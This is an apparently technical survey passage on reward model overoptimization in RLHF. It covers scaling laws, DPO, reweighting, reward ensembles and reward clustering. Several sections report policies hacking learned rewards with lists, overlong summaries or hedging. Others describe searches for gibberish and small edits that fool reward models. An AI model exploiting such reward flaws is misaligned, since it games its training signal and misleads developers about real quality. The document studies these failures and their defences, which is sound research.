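More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size. Fluri and colleagues proved that low held-out error can't guarantee that a reward model will withstand optimization, but it may still be a useful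 guide in ordinary cases.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Size mattered less than one might expect from Pan and colleagues' simulations, where larger policies often exploited a faulty reward more.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but no higher gold scores. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, in that it limited the damage by limiting how far the policy moved but did not steer it towards better answers. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

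Developers can also train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summarization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With the loosest limits on KL divergence, the policies performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, perhaps because both approaches depend on the same limited set of comparisons.

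### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gain in average true reward obeys

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

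The proof derives two limits, the first from the KL divergence. The starting policy chooses answers independently of their true rewards, which follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving K nats away from this policy can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), however good the information that guides the move.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data don't distinguish the other answers from average ones, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM compared answers that are relevant to the prompt. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The lower of the two limits applies.

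When K and M are large, a policy can achieve a gain of at least about 70% of this upper bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses up the M comparisons and ranks all the answers. For each prompt, the policy then draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and gives the highest-ranked one. The gain grows at the same rate if the comparisons are noisy.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the most favourable case, the data limit is 5.2 standard deviations, and a policy needs 13.3 nats to reach it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 5.6 and justify 2.3 more nats. Doubling the original limit would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons.

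Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The fit was slightly looser, at about 95%, when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

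This is strong evidence that the returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on ln M, without the square root, fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%), though it fitted the larger ones less well. The experiments also used no human labels and trained no policies, and choosing the best of 8,192 answers produces a KL divergence of only about 8 nats from the original model.

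The theory also treats the true rewards of different answers as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about any others. Real reward models do generalize to answers that were never compared, and in these experiments they had to, because every test prompt was new. The 5.2 standard deviations are therefore not a strict upper limit for real systems. The theory does not explain why true reward falls after its peak, because its proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimizing that estimate too far wastes effort but does no harm on average. The fall must come from errors that real reward models add.

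Fine-grained scores from a learned reward model don't by themselves justify more optimization. The model can output scores to six decimal places, but the comparisons it was trained on limit how much true reward a policy can gain by optimizing those scores. Developers who want to optimize a learned reward harder need far more comparisons, or a reward model that generalizes better from the ones they have.

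### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

One response to policy-induced shift is to collect new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a reward model fitted to fresh comparisons, the final gain rises by b × d × ln k. In the reinforcement learning example, covering a distance of 12.2 brings no gain in one round but a gain of 3.4 in four. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

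Fresh labels cost money, however. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proposed making better use of existing ones. They argue that a reward model usually can't match human preferences on every kind of answer, so training makes it most accurate on the kinds that are common in its data. Once the policy writes different answers, that is no longer the best compromise, and even unlimited labels of the old kind don't help.

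Suppose a simple reward model scores answers as a linear function of length, but actual quality rises up to 200 words and then falls. If most answers in the data have about 100 words, the fitted line slopes upwards, and the policy learns to write 300 words. Giving more weight to the few long answers in the data would make the line slope downwards and correct the policy.

Ackermann and colleagues calculate how much each comparison should count. Its weight is

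weight = (new probability / old probability of answer A) × (new probability / old probability of answer B)

If the current policy is four times as likely as the original to write A and three times as likely to write B, the comparison between A and B gets 12 times the weight. Refitting the reward model with these weights makes it accurate for the current policy, given enough data. Refitting requires no new answers or labels, only the probabilities that the original policy gave to the existing answers.

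The researchers refitted the reward model at intervals during training. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the refitted reward model should be accurate near the latest policy. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, summaries from ordinary reinforcement learning beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a gold model, and two refits raised this to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about three percentage points.

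The weights may not explain most of this improvement. In a separate experiment with one run per setting, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training and 71.7% with the full method. Changing only the KL penalty and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The researchers also had to flatten the weights severely, because the probabilities of long answers can change by enormous factors and a few comparisons would otherwise dominate. They raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

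Reweighting also can't supply information that the data lack. In the straight-line example, if no answer in the data has more than 200 words, no set of weights will show that quality falls beyond that length. Reweighting is therefore likely to help most when the policy has moved towards answers that were rare but present at the start. Combining the scores of several reward models is another response to the same problem.

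### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

New inputs pose a separate problem. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt shift, in which the prompts change, from response shift, in which a different model responds to the same prompts. They created prompt shift by training reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept the prompts and had a newer model write the responses. Policy-induced shift is a response shift caused by training the policy.

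*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest early study of how reward models handle new prompts. It trained them on one kind of task and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of tasks. Some of the shifts were large. A 30-billion-parameter reward model trained only on Python programming tasks picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. One trained on easy visual puzzles was right on 75% of much harder ones.

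Other tests examined what the reward models had learned. One prompt asked for an animal that barks, told the system not to answer in capitals, and said that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often gave the answer in capitals the higher score, despite the instruction. When prompts explicitly asked for a wrong answer, the reward models still scored the right one higher.

Good results on distant subjects therefore didn't mean that the models had learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. Clymer and colleagues noticed that the models' choices mostly matched a much simpler rule of preferring the answer to which the original language model assigned a higher probability. The choices matched this rule on 70% of test examples and the correct answer on only 66%. On ordinary tasks the more probable answer is usually also the correct one, since competent answers are more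 predictable than incompetent ones. The CoinRun agent went wrong because of a similar ambiguity in its training.

Larger reward models did better on the large shifts but, on average, not on the tests designed to expose wrong rules. Clymer and colleagues also tried seven ways of adapting a model to judge answers. On a selection of 15 difficult shifts, even the best was close to chance or worse on six. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so these accuracy figures are little evidence about today's reward models. The method still applies, because a test set can reveal a wrong rule only if it includes cases where that rule and the right one give different answers.

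### Meaningless text and small edits

Recent tests show that high accuracy on standard benchmarks still doesn't imply robustness. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless text that would score highly on a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts averaged 17.5 points, while the gibberish from the two searches averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the second search, all 800 pieces of gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

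Random strings of word fragments averaged −3.4 points, and none outscored GPT-5. The reward model scored most of this nonsense correctly, so unfamiliarity alone didn't cause its errors. They occurred on rare inputs that optimization could find, which is the situation Fluri and colleagues' theorem describes.

The searches used no KL penalty, which makes the result less worrying for ordinary training. Like the text Kwa and colleagues found, this gibberish may be too improbable for a policy to generate without a large rise in KL divergence. But developers who weaken or remove the penalty lose that protection.

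Small edits that leave the text readable can also mislead a reward model. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776 to July 4 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It switched to July 4 after the researchers added a warning that the August 2 answer might be misleading and a note that the July 4 answer was helpful and safe. In other cases, rewording both answers without changing their meaning was enough to reverse the preference. The researchers kept only pairs on which their edits had succeeded, so the study doesn't estimate how often an ordinary edit reverses a choice. Some readers might also reasonably mark down an answer that includes a warning that it may be misleading.

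To repair the models, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then used these features to train a small correction to the reward model's score. For a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model, the correction restored the right choice in 81% of the safety comparisons that added phrases had reversed, but in only 21% of those that rewording had reversed. Added phrases activate a few distinctive features, while rewording has more diffuse effects. The correction left about 95% of choices on unedited pairs unchanged.

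A reward model's accuracy can stay the same while its confidence in the better answers falls. If the model scores the better answer three points higher, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a 95% chance of being preferred. If spelling mistakes in the prompt reduce the lead to 0.4 points, the chance falls to 60%, but the model's choice still counts as correct. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore measure this confidence before and after a disturbance. They test ten conditions, including noise in users' prompts and changes in the style of answers. They consider a reward model suitable for a condition if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin that the user sets, and they use a statistical test to rule out chance.

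Zang and colleagues' test comes close to measuring whether a reward model degrades gracefully. They report that the weaknesses they measured also affected the performance of policies trained on the reward models. But the test covers only the conditions its user thinks of, so it will miss gibberish that nobody has searched for.

### Why judging may generalize further than generating

Given these failures, developers might prefer to skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, and in theory they would lose nothing by doing so. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and that generating new answers for it to score adds none. The paper proves that if policies and reward models can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact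 optimum, both methods produce the same policies.

In practice, training with a reward model worked better than training directly on the comparisons. The paper's experiments tested both methods on summarization, with the same comparisons, starting model, training formula and number of updates. With direct training, a 1.4-billion-parameter model produced summaries that beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% when it was trained on new summaries ranked by a reward model. Doubling the length of direct training raised the win rate only to 52.2%. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons also improved the directly trained policy, raising its win rate to 59.3%.

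The paper's preferred explanation is that judging can be simpler to learn than generating. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes only a few rules, so it is easier to learn than solving one. If a simple rule is enough to recognize good answers, a modest number of comparisons may be enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning can then use the rule to find good answers, including ones unlike any that people compared. Direct training has to use the same comparisons to learn how to produce good answers, which means choosing among many more possible policies. A learned reward can therefore generalize further than a policy trained directly on the same data.

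Lin and colleagues' results fit this account. A policy trained with DPO implicitly defines a reward, based on how much more probable training has made each answer. Lin and colleagues compared the accuracy of this implicit reward with that of separate reward models trained on the same data. On familiar data the two were equally good, with the separate reward model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data it was more accurate in over 90%, although its average lead was only three percentage points and its largest was seven.

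Both studies compare a learned reward model with direct training on preferences. Neither they nor the other language model experiments, from Gao and colleagues to Zhang and colleagues, compare a learned reward model with a coarse reward. A pass-or-fail reward might have peaked earlier than these learned rewards, or not at all. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of reward levels while keeping the rest of the reward the same, for example by rounding one reward model's scores.

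The argument about judging also has limits. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* presents its explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, not as proven. It applies only where judging an answer is simpler than producing one, which may not be true of a business strategy whose flaws take as much expertise to see as to avoid. And the simplest rule that fits the comparisons may be the wrong one. Rafailov and colleagues found that when they trained policies directly on preferences, smaller models relied much more than larger ones on the length of an answer, a very simple rule for judging.

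## Reward ensembles: what averaging and caution can repair

Several rules can fit the same comparisons, so two reward models trained on the same data may learn different rules. Both models can look equally good on answers like those in the data, yet give widely different scores to the unusual answers that a policy reaches during training. A reward ensemble combines the scores of several models, so that an answer doesn't get a high reward just because one model overrates it. This helps with errors that vary from model to model, but not with errors that all the models share.

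### Equally accurate models that disagree

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how far such models diverge. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial parameters and the sample of text it learns from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes.

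On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one to another. But when each model was used to pick the best of 16 new summaries, two models from different pretraining runs picked the same one only 40% of the time. Two models from the same pretraining run agreed 57% of the time, and random choice would give 6%. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

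Some disagreement between reward models is harmless. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely. But the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so two models' scores for a single answer aren't directly comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

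### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. A more cautious rule takes the minimum. Another subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean, so that disagreement lowers the score. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt, and the last rule subtracts half the variance:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ × variance |
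|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 3, 3, 2 | **4.0** | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 6, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.6 | **3** | 2.9 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.6 | 2 | **3.3** |

The mean favours A because of a single very high score, which may well be an error. The minimum favours B because one low score rules C out, even though three of the five models score C higher than B. Subtracting half the variance from the mean favours C, but this rule can penalise a high score. If the model that gave B a 6 had given it a 3, B's combined score would have risen from 2.9 to 3.0.

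The last rule is the cautious score from robust control, with τ = 1 and the members' spread as the uncertainty estimate. None of the three rules helps if all five models overrate the same answer.

### Early success with a simulated judge

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models. They copied Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons with different seeds. The members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

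The first tests used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached final gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models did when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but those that used the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

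The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Using the members' minimum score or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards answers that only some members overrated.

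These gains held for larger reward models and datasets, so an ensemble adds something that scale alone doesn't. But this experiment, like those of Gao and colleagues, treats the gold model's judgements as correct, so it could not detect biases in human labels that every ensemble member would learn.

### Exploits that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering users helpfully. They compared ensembles of five models from the same pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs. They used a larger T5 model to evaluate the results.

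Ensembles helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a single model's picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90.0%. Both ensembles averaged their members' rewards, which usually worked at least as well as the cautious rules. Taking the minimum was generally worse than averaging, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

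The limits of reward ensembles appeared again in reinforcement learning. The table gives the judge's average score for Reddit summaries after training on the mean of the smallest reward models, with a stronger and a weaker KL penalty.

| Reward used in training | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.01 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | −0.40 | −1.78 | −1.39 |
| Five models, one pretraining run | −0.39 | −1.31 | −0.92 |
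| Five models, five pretraining runs | −0.37 | −0.82 | −0.45 |

The most diverse ensemble avoided about two-thirds of the damage from weakening the penalty. That is probably an overestimate, because the T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may share their errors. For the largest reward models, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, and its ratings showed more reward hacking than the T5 judge's did. With those models, however, the T5 judge's scores for Reddit summaries kept rising as the penalty weakened.

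The researchers then looked for exploits that the ensembles had not prevented. In the helpfulness data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, but after training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. In the third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong but also told the reader less.

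The ensemble members rewarded the same habits, so combining them helped little. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and the reward models extended this preference to lengths far beyond those in the data. If five models all learn that longer is better, they may score a very long summary at 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.0. The mean is high, the minimum is almost as high, and the variance is close to zero. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data.

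### Caution based on distance from the data

Later work therefore tried to detect unfamiliar answers directly. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict both preferences and each next token in its training answers. If the policy writes a token that these predictions rule out, the method gives it the lowest possible value, while other tokens keep their ordinary value.

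This test for unfamiliarity identified many of the reward model's mistakes. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ensembles of four models still overoptimized, whether they used the minimum score or a variance penalty. With the new method, the gold score rose throughout training for all three sizes of reward model.

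The method can't correct a wrong preference within the familiar region. If raters favour confident answers over accurate ones, the policy can learn to sound confident using only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer. The method is therefore better suited to policy-induced shift than to new inputs.

### Averaging the models themselves

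An ensemble of ten large reward models takes about ten times as much compute to run as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute by giving one network three output layers, and found less overoptimization than with a single reward model. But the three outputs depend on the same internal features, so they can differ only in how those features are weighted.

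*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. It then averages the models' parameters, instead of their scores, to produce one reward model. This takes no more compute or memory to run than any single model in the group.

It is surprising that averaging parameters works, because a network's output isn't a linear function of them. Ramé and colleagues found that if two reward models share their pretraining, a model built from a weighted average of their parameters is at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies with the same weights. If one scores 70% and the other 72%, for example, a model halfway between them should score at least 71%. Networks trained from scratch lack this property.

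In a summarization task, a policy trained on an averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging more models delayed the fall in true reward during training but didn't prevent it. Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging the models' parameters handles mislabelled comparisons better than averaging their scores. Each model memorizes wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the parameters tends to preserve only what the models have in common.

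That is an advantage when the common part is correct. But the method needs shared pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found makes members' errors more alike. The method also produces only one score per answer, so developers lose the disagreement between members that the cautious rules depend on.

### More members can make a bias more reliable

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that explains both the successes and the failures. Suppose each reward model is drawn independently from all the models a training procedure might produce, and let r̄ be the average score over all those possible models. The true reward of a policy trained on the mean of n models then approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, and the expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

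If the errors average out to zero, r̄ is the true reward, so a large enough ensemble approaches the best policy that the KL penalty allows. If the models share a bias, adding members only makes the ensemble settle more reliably on the policy that is best for the biased score.

For example, suppose the procedure overrates exploits enough that reward models score them, on average, 0.1 points above correct answers, and that this difference is normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single model then ranks exploits above correct answers 63% of the time, the mean of five models 77% of the time, and the mean of 25 models 95% of the time. If exploits instead score 0.1 points below correct answers on average, a single model ranks them higher 37% of the time, and the mean of 25 models only 5% of the time.

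The number of members needed depends on the constant in the error bound as well as the 1/√n rate. The theorem requires bounded rewards, and the constant in its worst-case bound can be as large as e^(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest score in absolute value and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With m = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is nearly 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles, so the theorem is mainly useful for understanding what adding members can and can't fix.

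Cautious methods often make the same assumption about errors. Banerjee and colleagues strengthen the KL penalty for answers whose reward is more uncertain, which keeps those answers close to their starting probabilities. In their example with three possible answers, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. But the example assumes that the errors are independent and average zero, and that the developer knows how uncertain each score is.

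### What correlation costs

Real ensembles fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to measure where. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) / J

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of models, which is how many fully independent models would have an equally accurate mean:

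| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 25 models | Limit as models are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At an error correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of models is only as good as averaging two independent ones. Searching for high scores makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have light tails and average zero, the score of the highest-scoring of K answers exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. With K = 16 and σ = 1, this limit is 2.4 points for one model, 1.8 for five models with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.1 for five independent models.

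In the researchers' tests, four learned judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true equivalent may be higher than 1.5, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four share.

A second test used school mathematics problems with exact answers. On 120 problems with 32 attempted solutions each, choosing the solution with the highest mean score from five judges gave a correct one 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so checking answers would have found a correct solution far more often than the ensemble did. However, the model that wrote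 the solutions was very weak and got only 3% of them right.

Developers can't measure the models' shared error by looking at how much they disagree. Suppose all five models score long answers 2 points higher than short ones. Long answers may be 2 points better, or every model may overrate them by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so developers can't tell which is true from the scores alone. Moya and colleagues' result about pass-or-fail checks has the same form, and the remedy in both cases is outside evidence, such as an audit by people.

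### Caution in an earlier stage of training

Developers sometimes train a policy directly on comparisons, then continue with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautiously keeping the policy close to its starting point in the first stage can backfire. This approach seems safer because the policy would then enter the second stage writing answers the reward models can judge.

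They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of conservatism (0.31, 1.0 and 2.38). They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the mean score from three small reward models as the reward and checking the answers separately. They measured damage by adding up how much the reward's relative growth exceeded that of accuracy, ignoring periods when accuracy grew faster. Damage rose with conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146. The reward models also disagreed more about the more conservative policies' answers, although those answers were closer to the reward models' training data.

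This is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from only three settings in one family of models, and three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with the conservatism setting, so the experiment changed two things at once. In the least conservative run, the difference between the two growth rates fell as low as −3 million, probably because the formula divides by a starting accuracy close to zero. Negative values don't count toward the measure, so this could make that run look less damaging than it was.

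The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes the policy's answers less varied, but they measured almost the same entropy in all three versions. The derivation in their appendix also implies that entropy should rise with conservatism. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to test the second stage separately instead of assuming that caution in the first will carry over. It doesn't test cautious ensembles, because the policies were trained on the ensemble's mean reward.

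### How much of the error is shared

Eisenstein and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of how much of a reward model's score gain is specific to that model. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points higher than ordinary summaries. Other models from the same pretraining run scored them 1.96 points higher, and models from different pretraining runs scored them 1.68 points higher. About 11% of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the fine-tuning run, and another 13% to the pretraining run.

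An ensemble can remove most of that 24%. The remaining 76% contains both real improvement and errors that all the models share, and their scores can't separate the two. Shared errors probably matter more as optimization continues, because a policy trained on an ensemble gains little from exploiting one member's errors and much more from exploiting errors common to all of them. One would expect such a policy to produce lists and overlong summaries.

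Rich rewards are therefore fragile partly because of chance variation in training, which developers can reduce by averaging models with different pretraining. The rest of the fragility comes from what the data and the models have in common, and fixing it requires different data or an independent check. Averaging doesn't help with a fixed program check, such as a set of unit tests, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

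## Experiments that make the same reward coarser or finer

Researchers can reduce errors peculiar to one reward model by averaging several models, or by keeping one model and ignoring small differences in its scores. The second method makes the reward coarser without changing its source or the qualities it covers, so researchers can test the effect of detail by itself. In the experiments so far, coarsening helped when the discarded differences were mostly errors and hurt when they were real.

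### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Many prompts have several equally good answers, but a continuous reward almost never gives two answers the same score. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this problem separately from ordinary accuracy. Discriminative ability is the probability that a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Specificity is the probability that it treats two equally good answers as tied. Both measures count a difference of up to ε points as a tie. For answers a and b with scores r(a) and r(b),

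discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε), if a is better

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε), if a and b are equally good

One prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, Barbora Strýcová, Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah all won titles that year. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored these four correct answers −1.3, −1.7, −15.4 and −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, which ranked him above Farah. Across six correct and two wrong answers, with a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability was 83.3% but its specificity was only 25%.

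Training on such differences can change the policy's behavior. If a GRPO group contained only the four correct answers above, their advantages would be about +1.0, +1.0, −0.7 and −1.2. The policy would learn to stop naming Cabal and Farah, although all four answers deserve the same reward.

Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can have this flaw. In their model, answers are either good or bad, good answers score s points higher on average, and each score has an error spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. Every good answer then outscores every bad one. With a tolerance of ε × s, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). The average of the two is

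1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4

which peaks at 83% when ε is 2/3. A pass mark halfway between the two average scores achieves 100% on both measures.

The proof assumes that the true reward is coarse, so any difference in score between two good answers is an error by definition. A pass mark in the right place therefore discards no information about the true reward.

### Finding groups in the scores

In practice, nobody knows where the pass marks should go. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with reward clustering, which uses the reward model's uncertainty and requires no retraining.

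The reward model first scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off (dropout). The spread of the four scores estimates the model's uncertainty. The algorithm then treats each answer's score as a normal distribution with that spread and calculates, for every pair of answers, the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen margin. It merges answers into clusters in which every pair's probability exceeds a minimum, ranks the clusters by average score, and uses each cluster's rank as the reward for all its answers.

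For Skywork V1, the margin was 10 points and the minimum probability was 80%. If two answers' scores each have a standard deviation of 3 points and are 4 points apart, the probability is 92%, so the answers can share a cluster. If the scores are 8 points apart, the probability is 68%, so the answers can't.

The researchers tested clustering on benchmark questions with several correct answers. For the reward model GRM, clustering raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. For Skywork V1, specificity rose from 42% to 53% and discriminative ability fell by less than two points, although an appendix reports a specificity of only 44% for what appears to be the same setting. The average of the two measures improved for all four reward models.

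Splitting the scores at their median made that average worse for all four models. Discriminative ability fell to about 67%, because the median often separated equally good answers or grouped good answers with bad ones. A coarser reward is therefore better only if its boundaries fall where quality changes.

### Training on clustered scores

Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw to see how clustering affects training. In most of the training comparisons, the preferred answer followed the prompt's instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedged language, such as "possibly" and "maybe", instead of confident language. These hedging comparisons made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

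With 20%, a policy trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Its answer to one riddle began "You could be a Casino possibly". A policy trained on the clustered scores hedged less and kept its accuracy. With 10%, the raw scores did less damage. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% but failed badly with 20%.

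Clustering removes a bias only if the bias is small compared with real differences in quality. If the reward model had rewarded hedging as much as correctness, hedged and confident answers would have fallen into different clusters, and the policy would still have learned to hedge.

The researchers then used four publicly available reward models, each with a stronger and a weaker KL penalty. They tested the policies on following instructions, school mathematics and competition mathematics, which gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the difference was smaller in the other 14. The comparisons are not independent, because they tested each policy on all three tasks.

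In some cases, clustering only reduced the harm done by training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, accuracy on competition mathematics was 47.2% before training, 39.5% after training without clustering, and 45.9% after training with it.

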